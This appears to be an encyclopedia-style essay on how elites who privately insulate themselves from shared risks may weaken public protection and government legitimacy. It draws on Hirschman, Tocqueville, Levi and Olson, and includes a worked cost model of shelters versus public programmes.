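# Elite withdrawal from shared risk and the legitimacy of government during technological transitions

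## The claim and its terms

Elite withdrawal from shared risk occurs when rich or powerful people protect themselves privately from a danger that the rest of their society still faces. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a coastal village preparing for rising seas. The villagers can build a dam around the whole village, which none of them could do alone, but a household with enough money can build a wall around its own house instead. Once the richest households have done so, the others still need the dam and have to pay for it without the neighbours who could most easily have contributed.

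Applied to whole societies, the village story becomes a claim about government. It has five links:

1. Some people can insulate themselves from a shared risk.
2. Having done so, they do less to reduce the risk for everyone.
3. Other people notice, and come to think that those who rule them are less entitled to obedience.
4. People then comply less with taxes and rules and the state loses capacity, or unrest rises.
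5. Elites respond by buying more insulation.

The fifth link leads back to the first, so if all five held, the process would reinforce itself. But each link can fail on its own. A politician with a private shelter may still build public ones, out of conscience or to win re-election. People who despise their rulers may keep paying taxes. And a shelter nobody knows about cannot anger anyone, even if its owner has lost interest in public safety.

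Part of the claim appears in James Madison's *The Federalist 57* (1788), which defended the proposed US House of Representatives against the charge that it would sacrifice the many to the few. (Historians generally attribute the essay to Madison, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it.) One of Madison's reasons was that House members could make no law that did not apply to themselves and their friends. He thought this created a "communion of interests and sympathy of sentiments" between rulers and people, without which every government degenerates into tyranny. Madison stated this as a maxim; the essay's factual evidence is about the size of electoral districts.

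### Insulation and who can buy it

A shared risk is a danger, such as a flood, an epidemic or an invasion, that would fall on most members of a society unless something is done about it. The remedy is often a public good, meaning something that protects everyone once it exists, including those who did not pay for it. If a village needs a dam to prevent floods, for example, each villager would be protected either way and so has a reason to leave the cost to the others, which economists call free-riding.

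Insulation is any private arrangement that lowers a person's own loss from a shared risk without lowering anyone else's. It differs from free-riding because a free-rider still wants the dam and suffers if nobody builds it, while a household behind its own flood wall gains little from the dam. Gross and colleagues point out that greed cannot explain the choice of a private solution, since whoever makes it gives up the chance to benefit from other people's contributions. Fear that others will not contribute can explain it.

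Suppose a house worth $500,000 has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed by a flood over the next decade. The owner's expected loss is $50,000, so a dam that removed the danger would be worth about that much to the household. If the owner builds a wall that prevents 90% of the damage, the expected loss falls to $5,000. The dam is then worth only about $5,000 to the household, which gives the owner less incentive to support it. Money spent on the wall is also no longer available for the dam.

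One rich household losing interest would matter less if every household had the same say in what the village builds. This is why the claim focuses on elites, meaning the small group whose wealth or office gives it unusual influence over collective decisions. Sociologists often use a wider definition. In *Taking Stock*, a review of 164 empirical articles, Ajdacic, Schoenberger and colleagues (2026) quote Shamus Khan's description of elites as people with "vastly disproportionate control over or access to a resource", which includes leading artists and scientists as well as ministers and billionaires. They found no definition shared by the whole field. They also found that researchers who connect elites with broad social change mostly portray the change as unintended. The five links are compatible with that finding because they don't require a plot, only that many people each make a sensible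 decision about their own safety.

Moral hazard goes further than neglect. It means taking or allowing more risk because someone else will bear the loss. So far, the owner of the wall has only neglected a danger from the sea. If the same household also earned its living by dredging the sandbank that breaks the waves, it would profit from increasing a danger that fell mainly on its neighbours.

Insulation takes at least four forms, and they do not all have the same effect on the people left outside.

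- Physical insulation puts distance or a barrier between a person and the danger, as shelters, guards and remote houses do. It need not take anything from the public purse.
- Fiscal insulation means moving money or tax residence out of reach of the community that has to pay for protection. Here the harm to others is direct, because the common fund shrinks.
- Legal insulation is exemption from a rule, or impunity for breaking it. This is the form that Madison had in mind, and it differs from the others in that the state itself has to grant or tolerate it.
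- Service-based insulation replaces a public service with a private one: schools, clinics, fire crews. Its effect could go either way. A family that pays for a private clinic and goes on paying its taxes leaves more room in the public hospital, but it may also stop caring whether the public hospital is any good.

The sociologist Andrew Szasz calls several of these "inverted quarantine", in which people isolate themselves from a danger instead of isolating the danger. His examples include backyard fallout shelters, gated communities, bottled water and moves away from highly taxed cities. Szasz believes that such purchases have replaced public action. Jeremy Lott's *Shop Till You Drop?* (2008), a review of Szasz's book in The New Atlantis, gives a counterexample in which governments heavily restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while public health campaigns urged people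 to use sunscreen. This shows that private protection and a public remedy can coexist. But it is a mild test of the claim about elites, because sunscreen is cheap enough for almost anyone to buy and does nothing for the food chains that ozone loss also threatened.

### Why technological transitions matter

A technological transition is a period in which new technology changes who produces wealth and who holds power. Industrialisation was one, and the spread of artificial intelligence may be another. Such periods can create new dangers and new fortunes at the same time, so the people who can best afford to protect themselves from a risk may be the ones whose businesses produce it.

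The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, argued that advanced societies systematically produce risks along with wealth. But he doubted that the rich could escape these risks, and described a "boomerang effect" by which the hazards of modern industry sooner or later strike those who cause or profit from them. Radioactive fallout, for example, reaches expensive neighbourhoods too. If that were true of every modern danger, elites could not withdraw from shared risk and the claim would fail. Hatice Oğuz Özgür, in *Rethinking Risk Society from the Global South*, objects that Beck's universal language cannot explain why risks fall so unequally between former colonies and the countries that ruled them. The boomerang effect may also take decades, and somebody who expects to be safe for thirty years has much less reason to act now than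 somebody who expects to be safe for a week. People can also act on protection that they only believe they have.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

Enzo Rossi's *Critical responsiveness* (2025) opens with the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. The first concerns perceived legitimacy, the belief among the governed that those in power are entitled to be obeyed, and the second concerns normative legitimacy, the actual right to rule. A government can have either without the other. The third link in the claim is about perceived legitimacy, so evidence for it would not settle whether a government had lost its right to rule.

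The most influential account of perceived legitimacy comes from the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010, revised 2023), Weber called a regime legitimate when its participants had faith in it. That faith could rest on long tradition, a leader's personal appeal or trust in the legality of the system. Weber cared about it because it explained stability, since people who obey out of belief are more reliable than those who obey from habit or self-interest.

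Philosophers who ask about the actual right to rule would disagree about the village. Suppose the councillors have walled their own houses and let the dam decay. For Thomas Hobbes, a ruler is legitimate as long as the ruler protects the subjects, so the failing dam puts the council's legitimacy in doubt. Hobbes would not have objected to the private walls if the councillors had also kept the dam in repair. Bernard Williams also put security first, but thought that a state owes its people a justification of how it provides that security, and the councillors might find the walls hard to justify. John Locke based legitimacy on consent, so a council that the villagers had accepted might keep its authority despite a good deal of bad management, provided that it stayed within natural law. Whether elite insulation damages normative legitimacy therefore depends partly on whether the wrong lies in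 the unequal protection or in the failure to protect.

*The Legitimation of Power* (1991), by the political theorist David Beetham, falls between Weber and the philosophers. Beetham called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only belief, and rulers could manufacture belief, then the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. Beetham proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that people's own beliefs can justify it, which an observer can assess without asking them whether it is legitimate. Power must conform to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules, and the ruled must show consent through actions such as voting or swearing allegiance.

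Beetham's requirement of shared justification includes the condition that power visibly serves a general interest, and elite insulation would damage legitimacy by undermining this condition. The damage could also come before anyone complained. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, which, on this account, lost legitimacy as its results diverged from the votes cast, while people's beliefs about representation stayed the same.

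The condition also exposes a gap in the claim. When a minister escapes a danger that the ministry was supposed to control, the public can judge the government directly. When a private billionaire escapes it, people have reason to think less of the government only if they also believe that billionaires steer it or that it should have stopped them.

### Measuring what people believe

Beetham thought it pointless to ask people whether they believe their government is legitimate when scholars cannot agree on what the word means. Surveys mostly ask about trust. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich democracies, asks people how much they trust their national government on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that, on average across 33 member countries, 40% of people answered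 6 or more, which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust, and 43% answered 4 or less, which it counts as low or no trust. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* gives a figure of 27% for Americans asked an identical question in 2026.

These figures are only a rough proxy for perceived legitimacy. The OECD defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will behave as well as one expects, and someone can think a government incompetent and still feel bound by its laws. The same survey found the most trust in the police, courts and armed forces, so people who distrust a cabinet evidently do not distrust the whole state. A question about influence is more relevant to elite withdrawal. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that only 31% believed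 that people like them have a say in what the government does. Those who did were much more likely to trust the government. This is a correlation, and trust may shape the sense of having a say as much as the reverse.

Political scientists distinguish approval of a leader, trust in institutions, and acceptance of the political system. David Easton separated "specific" support, for particular leaders and policies, from "diffuse" support, for the system and its principles. He expected a reservoir of goodwill to protect diffuse support from passing disappointments. Pippa Norris later arranged these attitudes on a single scale, with approval of officeholders at one end and national identity at the other.

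Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, tested both ideas on a panel of Germans who answered the same questions repeatedly between 2016 and 2024. Satisfaction with the government swung widely and attachment to democracy much less, as Easton would have predicted. But a single scale fitted the attitudes better than two separate ones, and Menzner and Schweizer found little sign of a protective reservoir. A change in almost any of the attitudes tended to predict later changes in the others. A leader's fall in the polls after a scandal may therefore lower trust in institutions, at least in Germany, though the fall is not in itself a loss of legitimacy.

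Behaviour can also be used to measure legitimacy. Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, turned Beetham's scheme into scores for 72 countries by combining survey answers with the share of protests that involved violence, election turnout and the state's reliance on taxes that are fairly easy to evade, which the political scientist Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary. Gilley also insisted that backing a regime because it creates jobs is a judgement of legitimacy, unlike backing it "because I have a job", a distinction that trust questions miss. Adding behaviour to survey answers can change a country's score considerably. On survey answers alone, Egypt scored highest of the 72 countries, but it fell to 40th once Gilley included behaviour and gave extra weight to moral justification. Fear of answering honestly is one possible reason.

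However, Gilley's combined score would be a poor tool for testing the claim, because it includes tax payment and peaceful protest as parts of legitimacy, while in the claim they are consequences of it. Anyone who used the score to show that lost legitimacy reduces compliance would be partly comparing compliance with itself.

### What evidence can test each link

Property records, tax filings and statutes can show who has insulation, and casualty records can show whether it worked. It is much harder to find out whether insulation makes people do less for others, because the rich also differ from everyone else in many other ways. Formal models can establish the conditions under which insulated people would do less, but not whether those conditions hold. Researchers can assign private protection at random in laboratory experiments, as Gross and colleagues did with a version of the dam problem,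 but the stakes are small and the participants are seldom real elites. Natural experiments, in which a real event exposes some people and not others to a cause almost by chance, come closer to showing how actual decision-makers behave.

Researchers need surveys from before and after people learn of an elite's escape, preferably with the same respondents, to see whether the public reacts. To measure compliance, they need records of conduct, such as tax receipts, turnout or obedience to emergency rules, kept separate from the survey answers meant to explain that conduct. To find out whether elites then respond by withdrawing further, they need to trace the order of events over years or decades, mainly through history. Historical cases are also the most likely to show all five links together, but there are few of them, and a war or famine usually changes many other things at the same time.

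## Theories of what happens when the powerful can leave

The economist Albert Hirschman developed the best-known theory of why people who can escape a problem may stop trying to solve it. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for improvement by complaining, voting or protesting, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman examined how the possibility of exit affects the use of voice.

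### Why the loudest critics leave first

One of Hirschman's examples is a public school that starts to decline in a town with good private schools. The parents who mind the decline most are also the most likely to complain to the head teacher or campaign for a better school board. But if they can afford private school fees, they are the first to move their children. The school therefore loses its most effective critics early, when their complaints might still have helped. The parents who remain either care less about quality or cannot pay, and people who cannot pay tend to have less influence. Since taxes fund the school, officials may suffer little from the loss of pupils and may even welcome having fewer complaints. The decline continues, which gives the next group of parents a reason to leave.

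By contrast, when an expensive private school at the top of the range gets worse, its most demanding parents have nowhere better to go, so they stay and push for improvement. Hirschman therefore expected the gap between the best services and the rest to widen. In the village threatened by the sea, the household with the most fear and the most money builds its own wall first, and its fear then no longer leads it to support the dam.

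Hirschman thought that loyalty could slow this process, because people who are attached to an institution put up with it longer and complain in the meantime. He also noted that nobody can leave a public good completely. Parents who choose a private school still live among people the public school taught, so they keep some interest in its quality. How much interest they keep depends on how they leave. In *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, Dowding and John distinguish moving to another place from switching to a private provider. A family that moves away takes its taxes and votes with it, unlike one that only switches to a private school.

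The theory also assumes that the departing voices were worth keeping. In *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, Magness asks what would happen if vouchers, which pay for places at private schools, drew away the most racist parents instead of those most concerned about quality. The question arose in the American South around 1960, when some white parents saw vouchers as a way to keep their children in segregated schools. Their exit would have removed a voice for segregation from the public schools. Likewise, the village would benefit if an elite that had used its influence to block the dam lost interest in it.

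### When the threat of leaving helps

Tiebout (1956) made a case for exit fourteen years before Hirschman's book. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* starts from the problem of free-riding, which gives people a reason to understate how much they want a public good and which voting does not solve very well. But someone who moves to a suburb for its schools or its beach reveals that preference. If there are enough towns, each with its own mix of taxes and services, people will sort themselves into the towns that suit them, much as customers choose between shops.

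Tiebout's model explicitly assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that they need not live near a job, and Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends. Finally, it assumes that no town's services help or harm its neighbours. The first few assumptions describe the rich much better than they describe anyone else. The last one excludes many shared risks, such as epidemics, which spread between towns. Tiebout offered the model for local services only, and accepted that the problem remained for national ones.

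Hirschman also took the benefits of exit seriously. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he recalled that Montesquieu had welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Rulers could no longer seize a fortune at will, so they had to "govern with greater wisdom than they themselves might have intended". Adam Smith made a similar argument about taxes. Owners of capital, unlike landowners, can take their property elsewhere, and the work it supported then stops.

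By the 1970s, however, Hirschman thought this same power had become a menace. Wealthy people in many countries were moving money abroad in response to social reforms and taxes on their privileges, as well as arbitrary rule. He suggested that the rich behave differently in the largest and most powerful countries, where they feel their capital has nowhere else to go. There they campaign in defence of capitalism but also concede reforms. Hirschman thought Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States fitted this pattern, but admitted that the model did not explain an important group of small countries.

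Governments can also change their policies when ordinary people leave. Between 1956 and 1961 about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year, and in 1958 the country adopted, without opposition, an economic plan designed to keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman could not tell how much of the fall was due to the plan rather than Britain's weaker economy. East Germany faced a similar outflow and built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop it. Hirschman (1993) found that emigration and mass demonstrations together brought down the East German regime in 1989, whereas for most of its history people had used one or the other.

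In all these cases, the government stood to lose something when people or money left. Building a private shelter doesn't threaten the government with such a loss, so the benefits of exit that Montesquieu described, and that formal bargaining models make more precise, mostly apply to fiscal insulation. Even then, the government has a reason to please people who can credibly threaten to leave, and they may prefer lower taxes to public works such as a dam.

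### Privileges without duties

Hirschman explains why protection might get worse. Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, tries to explain why people come to hate a privileged class. He begins by asking why the revolution against feudal privilege broke out in France, where peasants had been free for so long that nobody remembered when serfdom ended. In much of Germany, peasants were still serfs in the 1780s. They could not leave the estate or marry without the lord's permission, and in some places they owed him three days' work a week.

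Tocqueville argues that the French nobles kept their privileges after they stopped governing. In earlier centuries nobles had kept order, run the courts and helped the weak, and "the burdens they imposed were endured in consideration of the security they afforded". By the eighteenth century royal officials and elected villagers did almost all of this work. The lord still collected a fee when a peasant bought land, charged tolls and market dues, and often made peasants use his mill. These charges were lighter than in Germany, but peasants no longer received services in return for them.

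Tocqueville gives equal weight to a second cause, which is that French peasants had become landowners and feudal dues fell on whoever owned the land. He supports this with the German districts along the Rhine, where peasants also owned land and revolutionary ideas spread fastest. But those peasants lived almost as freely as the French did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effect of nobles no longer governing. The comparison with England has the same problem. English landowners kept feudal dues and ran local government without provoking much hatred, but few English peasants owned their farms. In another chapter of *The Ancien Régime and the French Revolution* (2011 translation), Tocqueville adds that political liberty forced the English classes to stay in contact and find common ground when they needed to.

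The French case also differs from elite withdrawal because the Crown had taken many of the nobles' duties from them over several centuries. If Tocqueville is right, a privileged class can lose its standing even if it never chose to neglect anyone.

Tocqueville describes resentment, and Margaret Levi has studied when people stop complying. *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi 2019) restates her argument, first developed in the 1980s, that people pay taxes or accept other legal duties partly out of obligation when the government keeps its promises, acts fairly and can punish free-riders. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because the law requires people to comply but fear of punishment is not their main reason for doing so. She uses the term contingent consent for cases where people may refuse, such as volunteering for an army.

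Levi then separates trust from legitimacy. A trustworthy government delivers what it promised by fair procedures, while a legitimate one can also justify its power and policies by principles that most people accept. She expects people to behave in three ways:

- Those who think the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion.
- Those who think it trustworthy comply if they believe that it will make free-riders comply as well.
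- Those who think it both trustworthy and legitimate comply without coercion and without any assurance about other people.

A tax exemption for the rich would therefore do damage fastest among people who trust the government but do not feel bound to it by principle, because they are the ones watching what others pay. People who also think the government is legitimate would keep paying for a while, unless the exemption itself violated their principles.

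Levi's evidence supports the general importance of fairness more than any particular effect of elite insulation. French-speaking Canadians resisted military service in both world wars, but they objected to broken promises about language and believed that conscription for an overseas war was unconstitutional. Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler also found signs in African survey data of a virtuous circle in which better government leads to stronger feelings of obligation. The data covered people's stated willingness to pay tax but not whether they paid it. But in more recent research that Levi reviews, rural people with poor services often trust their government more than people with fairly good services do, and their expectations seem to matter more than the services they receive. People may therefore be less angry at an elite that has always been insulated from shared risks than at one that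 has recently become so.

### The American argument of the 1990s

In the 1990s several American writers argued that their country's elite was withdrawing. In *The Work of Nations* (1991), Robert Reich, a political economist who later became US labour secretary, described a growing class of "symbolic analysts", such as lawyers, engineers and consultants, who earn their living by working with information. He argued that they sold their skills to the whole world and so depended less on how well their neighbours were doing. He called their withdrawal "the secession of the successful". They lived in private communities, worked in the suburbs and resisted spending their taxes anywhere else.

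When Reich repeated this warning to graduates of the University of Maryland, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, replied that he was in effect telling them not to succeed or make their families safe. It presented the withdrawal as a way of opting out of government failure. If public schools and policing had got worse before people withdrew, private schools and guards were a consequence of the decline, though they might still have made it harder to reverse.

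In *The revolt of the elites*, an essay published posthumously in Harper's Magazine, the historian Christopher Lasch (1994) went further than Reich and asked whether American elites had cancelled their allegiance to the country. A version of the argument in The Independent defines the privileged classes broadly, as the top 20% of Americans. They had private schools, hired guards and medical insurance through their employers, and had thereby "removed themselves from the common life". Lasch thought they had more in common with their counterparts in Brussels or Hong Kong than with most of their fellow citizens.

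The Wilson Quarterly's *Blaming the Elites* groups Lasch with Reich and several other writers who blamed the winners of the previous two decades for abandoning everyone else. But Reich's argument was mainly economic, whereas a London Review of Books review of Lasch's book called him a consistent anti-liberal who also objected to individualism, social mobility and the idea of progress. So Lasch could have condemned the elite's way of life even if public services had remained excellent.

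Both writers describe a pattern without testing what caused it. A fifth of the population is also far too large to count as an elite in the narrow sense, but the size of the group matters politically. Public schools keep plenty of articulate defenders if only a few billionaires leave, but they may not if every lawyer and doctor in the city leaves as well.

### Insulated rulers and social collapse

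Some writers have linked the isolation of rulers to the fall of societies. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun made an early version of this argument in the *Muqaddimah* (1377). He argued that a new dynasty takes power because its followers have strong group solidarity, or *asabiyya*, built through hardship and mutual defence. Once in power, they settle into luxury and rely on city walls and hired soldiers for protection. The ruler pushes old companions aside and raises taxes to pay for the court and the army. Solidarity fades over about three generations, until a tougher group from the margins takes over.

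In *Ibn Khaldun: An Intellectual Biography* (2018), the historian Robert Irwin warned against treating Ibn Khaldun as if he were a modern social scientist. Ibn Khaldun's cycle drew heavily on North African dynasties with armed tribes at their borders. It fits the Ottoman Empire poorly because one dynasty ruled there for about six centuries.

Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) comes closest to the claim about shared risk. Diamond argued that elites are more likely to pursue policies that harm everyone else when they can shield themselves from the consequences. He thought the chiefs of medieval Norse Greenland had protected their own position while the land deteriorated, which in the end meant only that they starved last. He contrasted Greenland with the Netherlands, where rich and poor alike live on land below sea level. He believed this shared exposure helped explain why the Dutch take flood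 defence and the environment so seriously.

Archaeologists and historians objected to much of this. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, argued that Diamond had mistaken adaptation and migration for collapse and had blamed societies for damage that colonisers did. On Greenland, Andrew Dugmore, Thomas McGovern and colleagues (2012) concluded that the Norse had adapted well to the Arctic for centuries, and that their settlements ended because of a combination of climate, trade and other outside changes. Selfish chiefs may have made things worse, but nobody can test whether the settlements would have lasted longer if the chiefs had been the first to starve.

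In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, uses "Goliath" to mean a large society in which a few people dominate the rest, ultimately by force. He argues that competition for status leads its elites to extract more and more wealth, which leaves the society unequal, corrupt and too fragile to withstand a drought or invasion. He also argues that ordinary people often lived better after such a society fell, and points to taller skeletons from after the fall of Rome. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins took a gloomier view in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), citing the disappearance of pottery, coins and tiled roofs. The two kinds of evidence can be compatible, since people may eat better when there are fewer of them and still lose most of their manufactured goods.

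Kemp's theory is mainly about extraction, and insulation is only part of it. All three writers also face the problem that most large societies in history, including those that lasted for centuries, were unequal and had well-protected rulers. To show that insulation caused a collapse, researchers would have to find that the societies that fell had more of it than similar ones that survived.

### Three routes from insulation to lost legitimacy

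The theories describe at least three ways in which private protection could make rulers lose their legitimacy. In Hirschman's, rulers who have private protection put less effort into protecting everyone else. If councillors neglect the dam, the villagers lose confidence in them when the sea comes in, even if nobody knows about the councillors' private walls. This doesn't happen if somebody else maintains the dam, or if the villagers blame the weather.

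Another route, which matters most to Tocqueville and Levi, is perceived unfairness. Even if the councillors have kept the dam in perfect order, the villagers see the walls and conclude that the council protects its own members better than it protects them. This requires that people find out about the walls and consider them unjustified. They might not mind a wall around the house of the village's only doctor.

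Insulation can also signal danger. Suppose the harbourmaster, who alone reads the tide gauge, announces that the village is safe and then quietly builds a wall. The neighbours will stop believing the announcement, even if they don't envy the wall. This happens only if they think the harbourmaster knows something they don't.

The signal is easy to misread when the buyer is very rich. A $1 million shelter costs somebody with $10 billion one ten-thousandth of their wealth. The same share of a household's $100,000 would be $10, and plenty of people would spend $10 on protection against a disaster they thought extremely unlikely. The purchase therefore shows little more than that the owner considers the danger possible. A signal can even help the public if it alerts people to a real danger in time for them to demand a dam.

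The routes need different remedies. Secrecy would block the unfairness and the signal, at least until somebody leaked the story, but would do nothing about neglect. A law forcing the councillors to fund the dam would deal with neglect but not the unfairness. If the villagers have stopped believing the harbourmaster, they probably need an independent reading of the tide gauge.

### Is it wrong to impose a risk without sharing it?

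Some critics of insulated elites would say that they do wrong even if nobody notices or objects. In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who impose a risk on others should bear it themselves.
2. Insulated elites do not bear the risks that they impose.
3. Therefore they have no right to impose those risks.

Nassim Taleb's *Skin in the Game* (2018) is a popular defence of the first premise. One of its examples is the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The rule gives builders a strong reason to be careful, and it appeals to a widespread sense of fairness.

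Imposing a risk on others can be acceptable even if the person imposing it doesn't share it. A surgeon exposes a patient to serious risk and bears none of it, but the patient has agreed, stands to benefit and can sue if the surgeon is careless. Sharing a risk equally also isn't enough to justify imposing it. A captain who takes an overcrowded ferry into a storm has no right to do so, even though he faces the same danger as the passengers.

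A general who orders an attack from headquarters far behind the lines is a harder case, because conscripts have not agreed to fight. The general has a good reason to stay back, since an army that loses its commander in the first hour will probably lose more soldiers. The general's right to give the order seems to depend on whether a legitimate government authorised the war, whether the plan takes proper care of soldiers' lives, and whether anyone can dismiss the general for wasting them. Exposure to danger matters more in deciding who has to fight at all, so the American draft of 1863, which let men pay for exemption, raises a different complaint.

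A head of state in a protected bunker resembles the general in some ways. The country needs somebody who can command its forces or negotiate a ceasefire, so the bunker protects the public as well as its occupant. It also belongs to the office and passes to the next holder. However, the head of state may have chosen the war. Elections, a free press and a parliament give a leader reasons to avoid a reckless war even from inside a bunker, but personal danger may be one of the few restraints on a dictator.

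These cases suggest that equal exposure to risk usually matters less than consent and accountability, but becomes important when they are missing. However, no government could require every citizen's consent to every road, power station or vaccine, because a single refusal would stop each of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, I may fairly endanger you with my car because you may endanger me with yours and we both benefit from having roads. Elites who create dangers but have escaped most of those created by others would be breaking that bargain.

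The second premise applies to fewer people than it may appear, because they must both create or maintain a danger and have protection from it, like the household that dredges the sandbank from behind its own wall. Someone who buys a remote farm as a refuge from pandemics has sought protection but has not caused a pandemic. Even people who meet both conditions are often only partly protected, because they would still lose businesses, friends and the society that gives their money its value.

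Even with both premises, the conclusion needs another step. A duty to share a risk might be met in other ways, such as by compensating the people exposed to it, and someone who compensated them fully would then have done no wrong. A government that has no right to impose one risk may also still have the right to rule in other matters. But compensation and accountability both usually come after the harm. Voters can remove a minister who mishandled a flood, but a disaster large enough to destroy the courts and the electorate would leave nobody to remove officials or receive compensation. Any restraint on the people who take such a risk therefore has to work beforehand.

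## Models of when elites pay for shared protection

One restraint on rulers before a disaster is their own stake in avoiding it. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson recalled reading about a monarchist in a poor Italian village who argued that a king owns his country and so repairs it, as a homeowner repairs faulty wiring. Olson wanted to know how much of this would be true of a completely selfish king.

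### The ruler's share

Olson used the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s to explain why a ruler would pay for public order. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes what he finds and leaves, so people have little reason to produce anything he could steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only part of what people produce each year. He also gains by paying for order, and for any other public good that adds more to his tax revenue than it costs. Olson called this an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole society large enough that a ruler gains by making it prosper.

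Suppose that taxes bring the ruler one-third of any increase in national income. A canal that costs $1 million and raises national income by $2 million would earn the ruler only about $670,000, so the ruler doesn't build it, even though the country would gain. The ruler would build a canal that raised income by $4 million. The ruler keeps spending until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to national income, because the ruler's third of that gain just covers the dollar.

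A ruling majority has a larger stake than an autocrat because its members also earn wages and profits. If they earn 60% of the country's income and collect a 25% tax from everyone, they receive 70% of any increase: the 25% in tax plus 60% of the remaining 75%. They would keep spending until the last dollar added only about $1.43 to the country's income. McGuire and Olson proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that such a majority always redistributes less than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of the country's income, which they called a "super-encompassing" interest, it redistributes nothing.

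The same reasoning applies to losses. A ruler who would bear a third of all flood damage has reason to spend on dams until another dollar would prevent only three dollars of expected damage. If private protection removes half of the ruler's loss, the ruler's share falls to a sixth, and the ruler has reason to stop when another dollar would still prevent six dollars of damage. If it removes 80%, that threshold rises to fifteen dollars.

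However, the effect of insulation depends on what it covers. A bunker protects a ruler's life but not the taxes from flooded farms, so a ruler who lives off those taxes keeps a large stake in the dam. Money abroad reduces that stake. Olson also argued that autocrats who expect a short reign gain more by confiscating property than by taxing it for years. A ruler who has a house and a fortune in another country, and could leave at any time, may reason similarly.

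A ruler with a smaller stake in society doesn't always provide fewer public goods. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015) shows that heavy redistribution can shrink the tax base so much that the government invests more in public goods to recover some of the loss. A selfish autocrat could therefore invest more than a benevolent one. The model treats the government as a single actor that keeps power indefinitely at no cost, so it leaves out the risk that a ruler who neglects public goods will be overthrown.

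### How a shelter can turn support into opposition

Elites often have to decide whether to support a particular programme, rather than how much to spend in total. In an invented example, with costs in millions of dollars, a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would cost a society 1,000. A public programme costing 60 would cut the chance to 10%. The elite would bear 30% of the loss, or 300, and pay 40% of the tax for the programme, or 24.

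Without the programme, the elite's expected cost is 60, which is 20% of 300. With it, the elite has an expected loss of 30 and pays 24 in tax, for a total of 54. The elite supports the programme because it lowers their expected cost by 6.

Now suppose that the elite can buy a shelter for 20 that removes 80% of its loss, leaving 60. Without the programme, the elite's expected cost is 32, which is 20% of 60 plus the price of the shelter. With the programme, it pays 6 in expected losses, 20 for the shelter and 24 in tax, a total of 50. The elite opposes the programme because it would be worse off by 18. Everyone else would bear 700 of the loss and pay 36 in tax. Their expected cost is 106 with the programme and 140 without it.

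| | Elite | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shelter nor programme | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Programme only | 54 | 106 | 160 |
| Shelter only | 32 | 140 | 172 |
| Shelter and programme | 50 | 106 | 156 |

Much weaker insulation than this would also turn the elite against the programme. Without insulation, the programme reduces the elite's expected loss by 30. If insulation removes a fraction *k* of the loss, the programme reduces it by only 30 × (1 − *k*). The elite supports the programme as long as this reduction is more than its tax of 24, which requires *k* to be below 0.2.

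The tipping point is so low because the elite gained little from the programme in the first place. If the programme cost 30 instead of 60, the elite's tax would be 12 and the tipping point would rise to 60%. If it cost 10, the tipping point would be about 87%, and the elite would support the programme even with the shelter. So insulation is most likely to destroy support for expensive protection that was barely worth its price to the elite, though support for very cheap measures may survive.

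The harm in this example comes from the elite withdrawing its support, which costs everyone else 34, and not from the shelter itself. Total cost is lowest, at 156, when the society has both the shelter and the programme, because the shelter costs 20 and still prevents 24 of expected losses. Even without the programme, the shelter lowers the total from 200 to 172 and leaves everyone else no better or worse off.

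That harm also depends on the elite's power to block the programme. Everyone else would be willing to pay for all of it, because their cost would then be 130, still less than 140. They could also offer to pay 20 of the elite's 24 in tax. The elite's cost would then be 30 and everyone else's 126, so both groups would be better off than with the shelter alone.

One obstacle to such a deal is that neither group can bind itself. Once the programme existed, the other taxpayers might vote to restore the elite's share, or the elite might keep its tax cut and let the programme decay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in explaining the economics prize won by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, cites this commitment problem as a reason institutions that are bad for society as a whole can last. People might also refuse the deal because they resent paying the rich to stop obstructing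 a dam.

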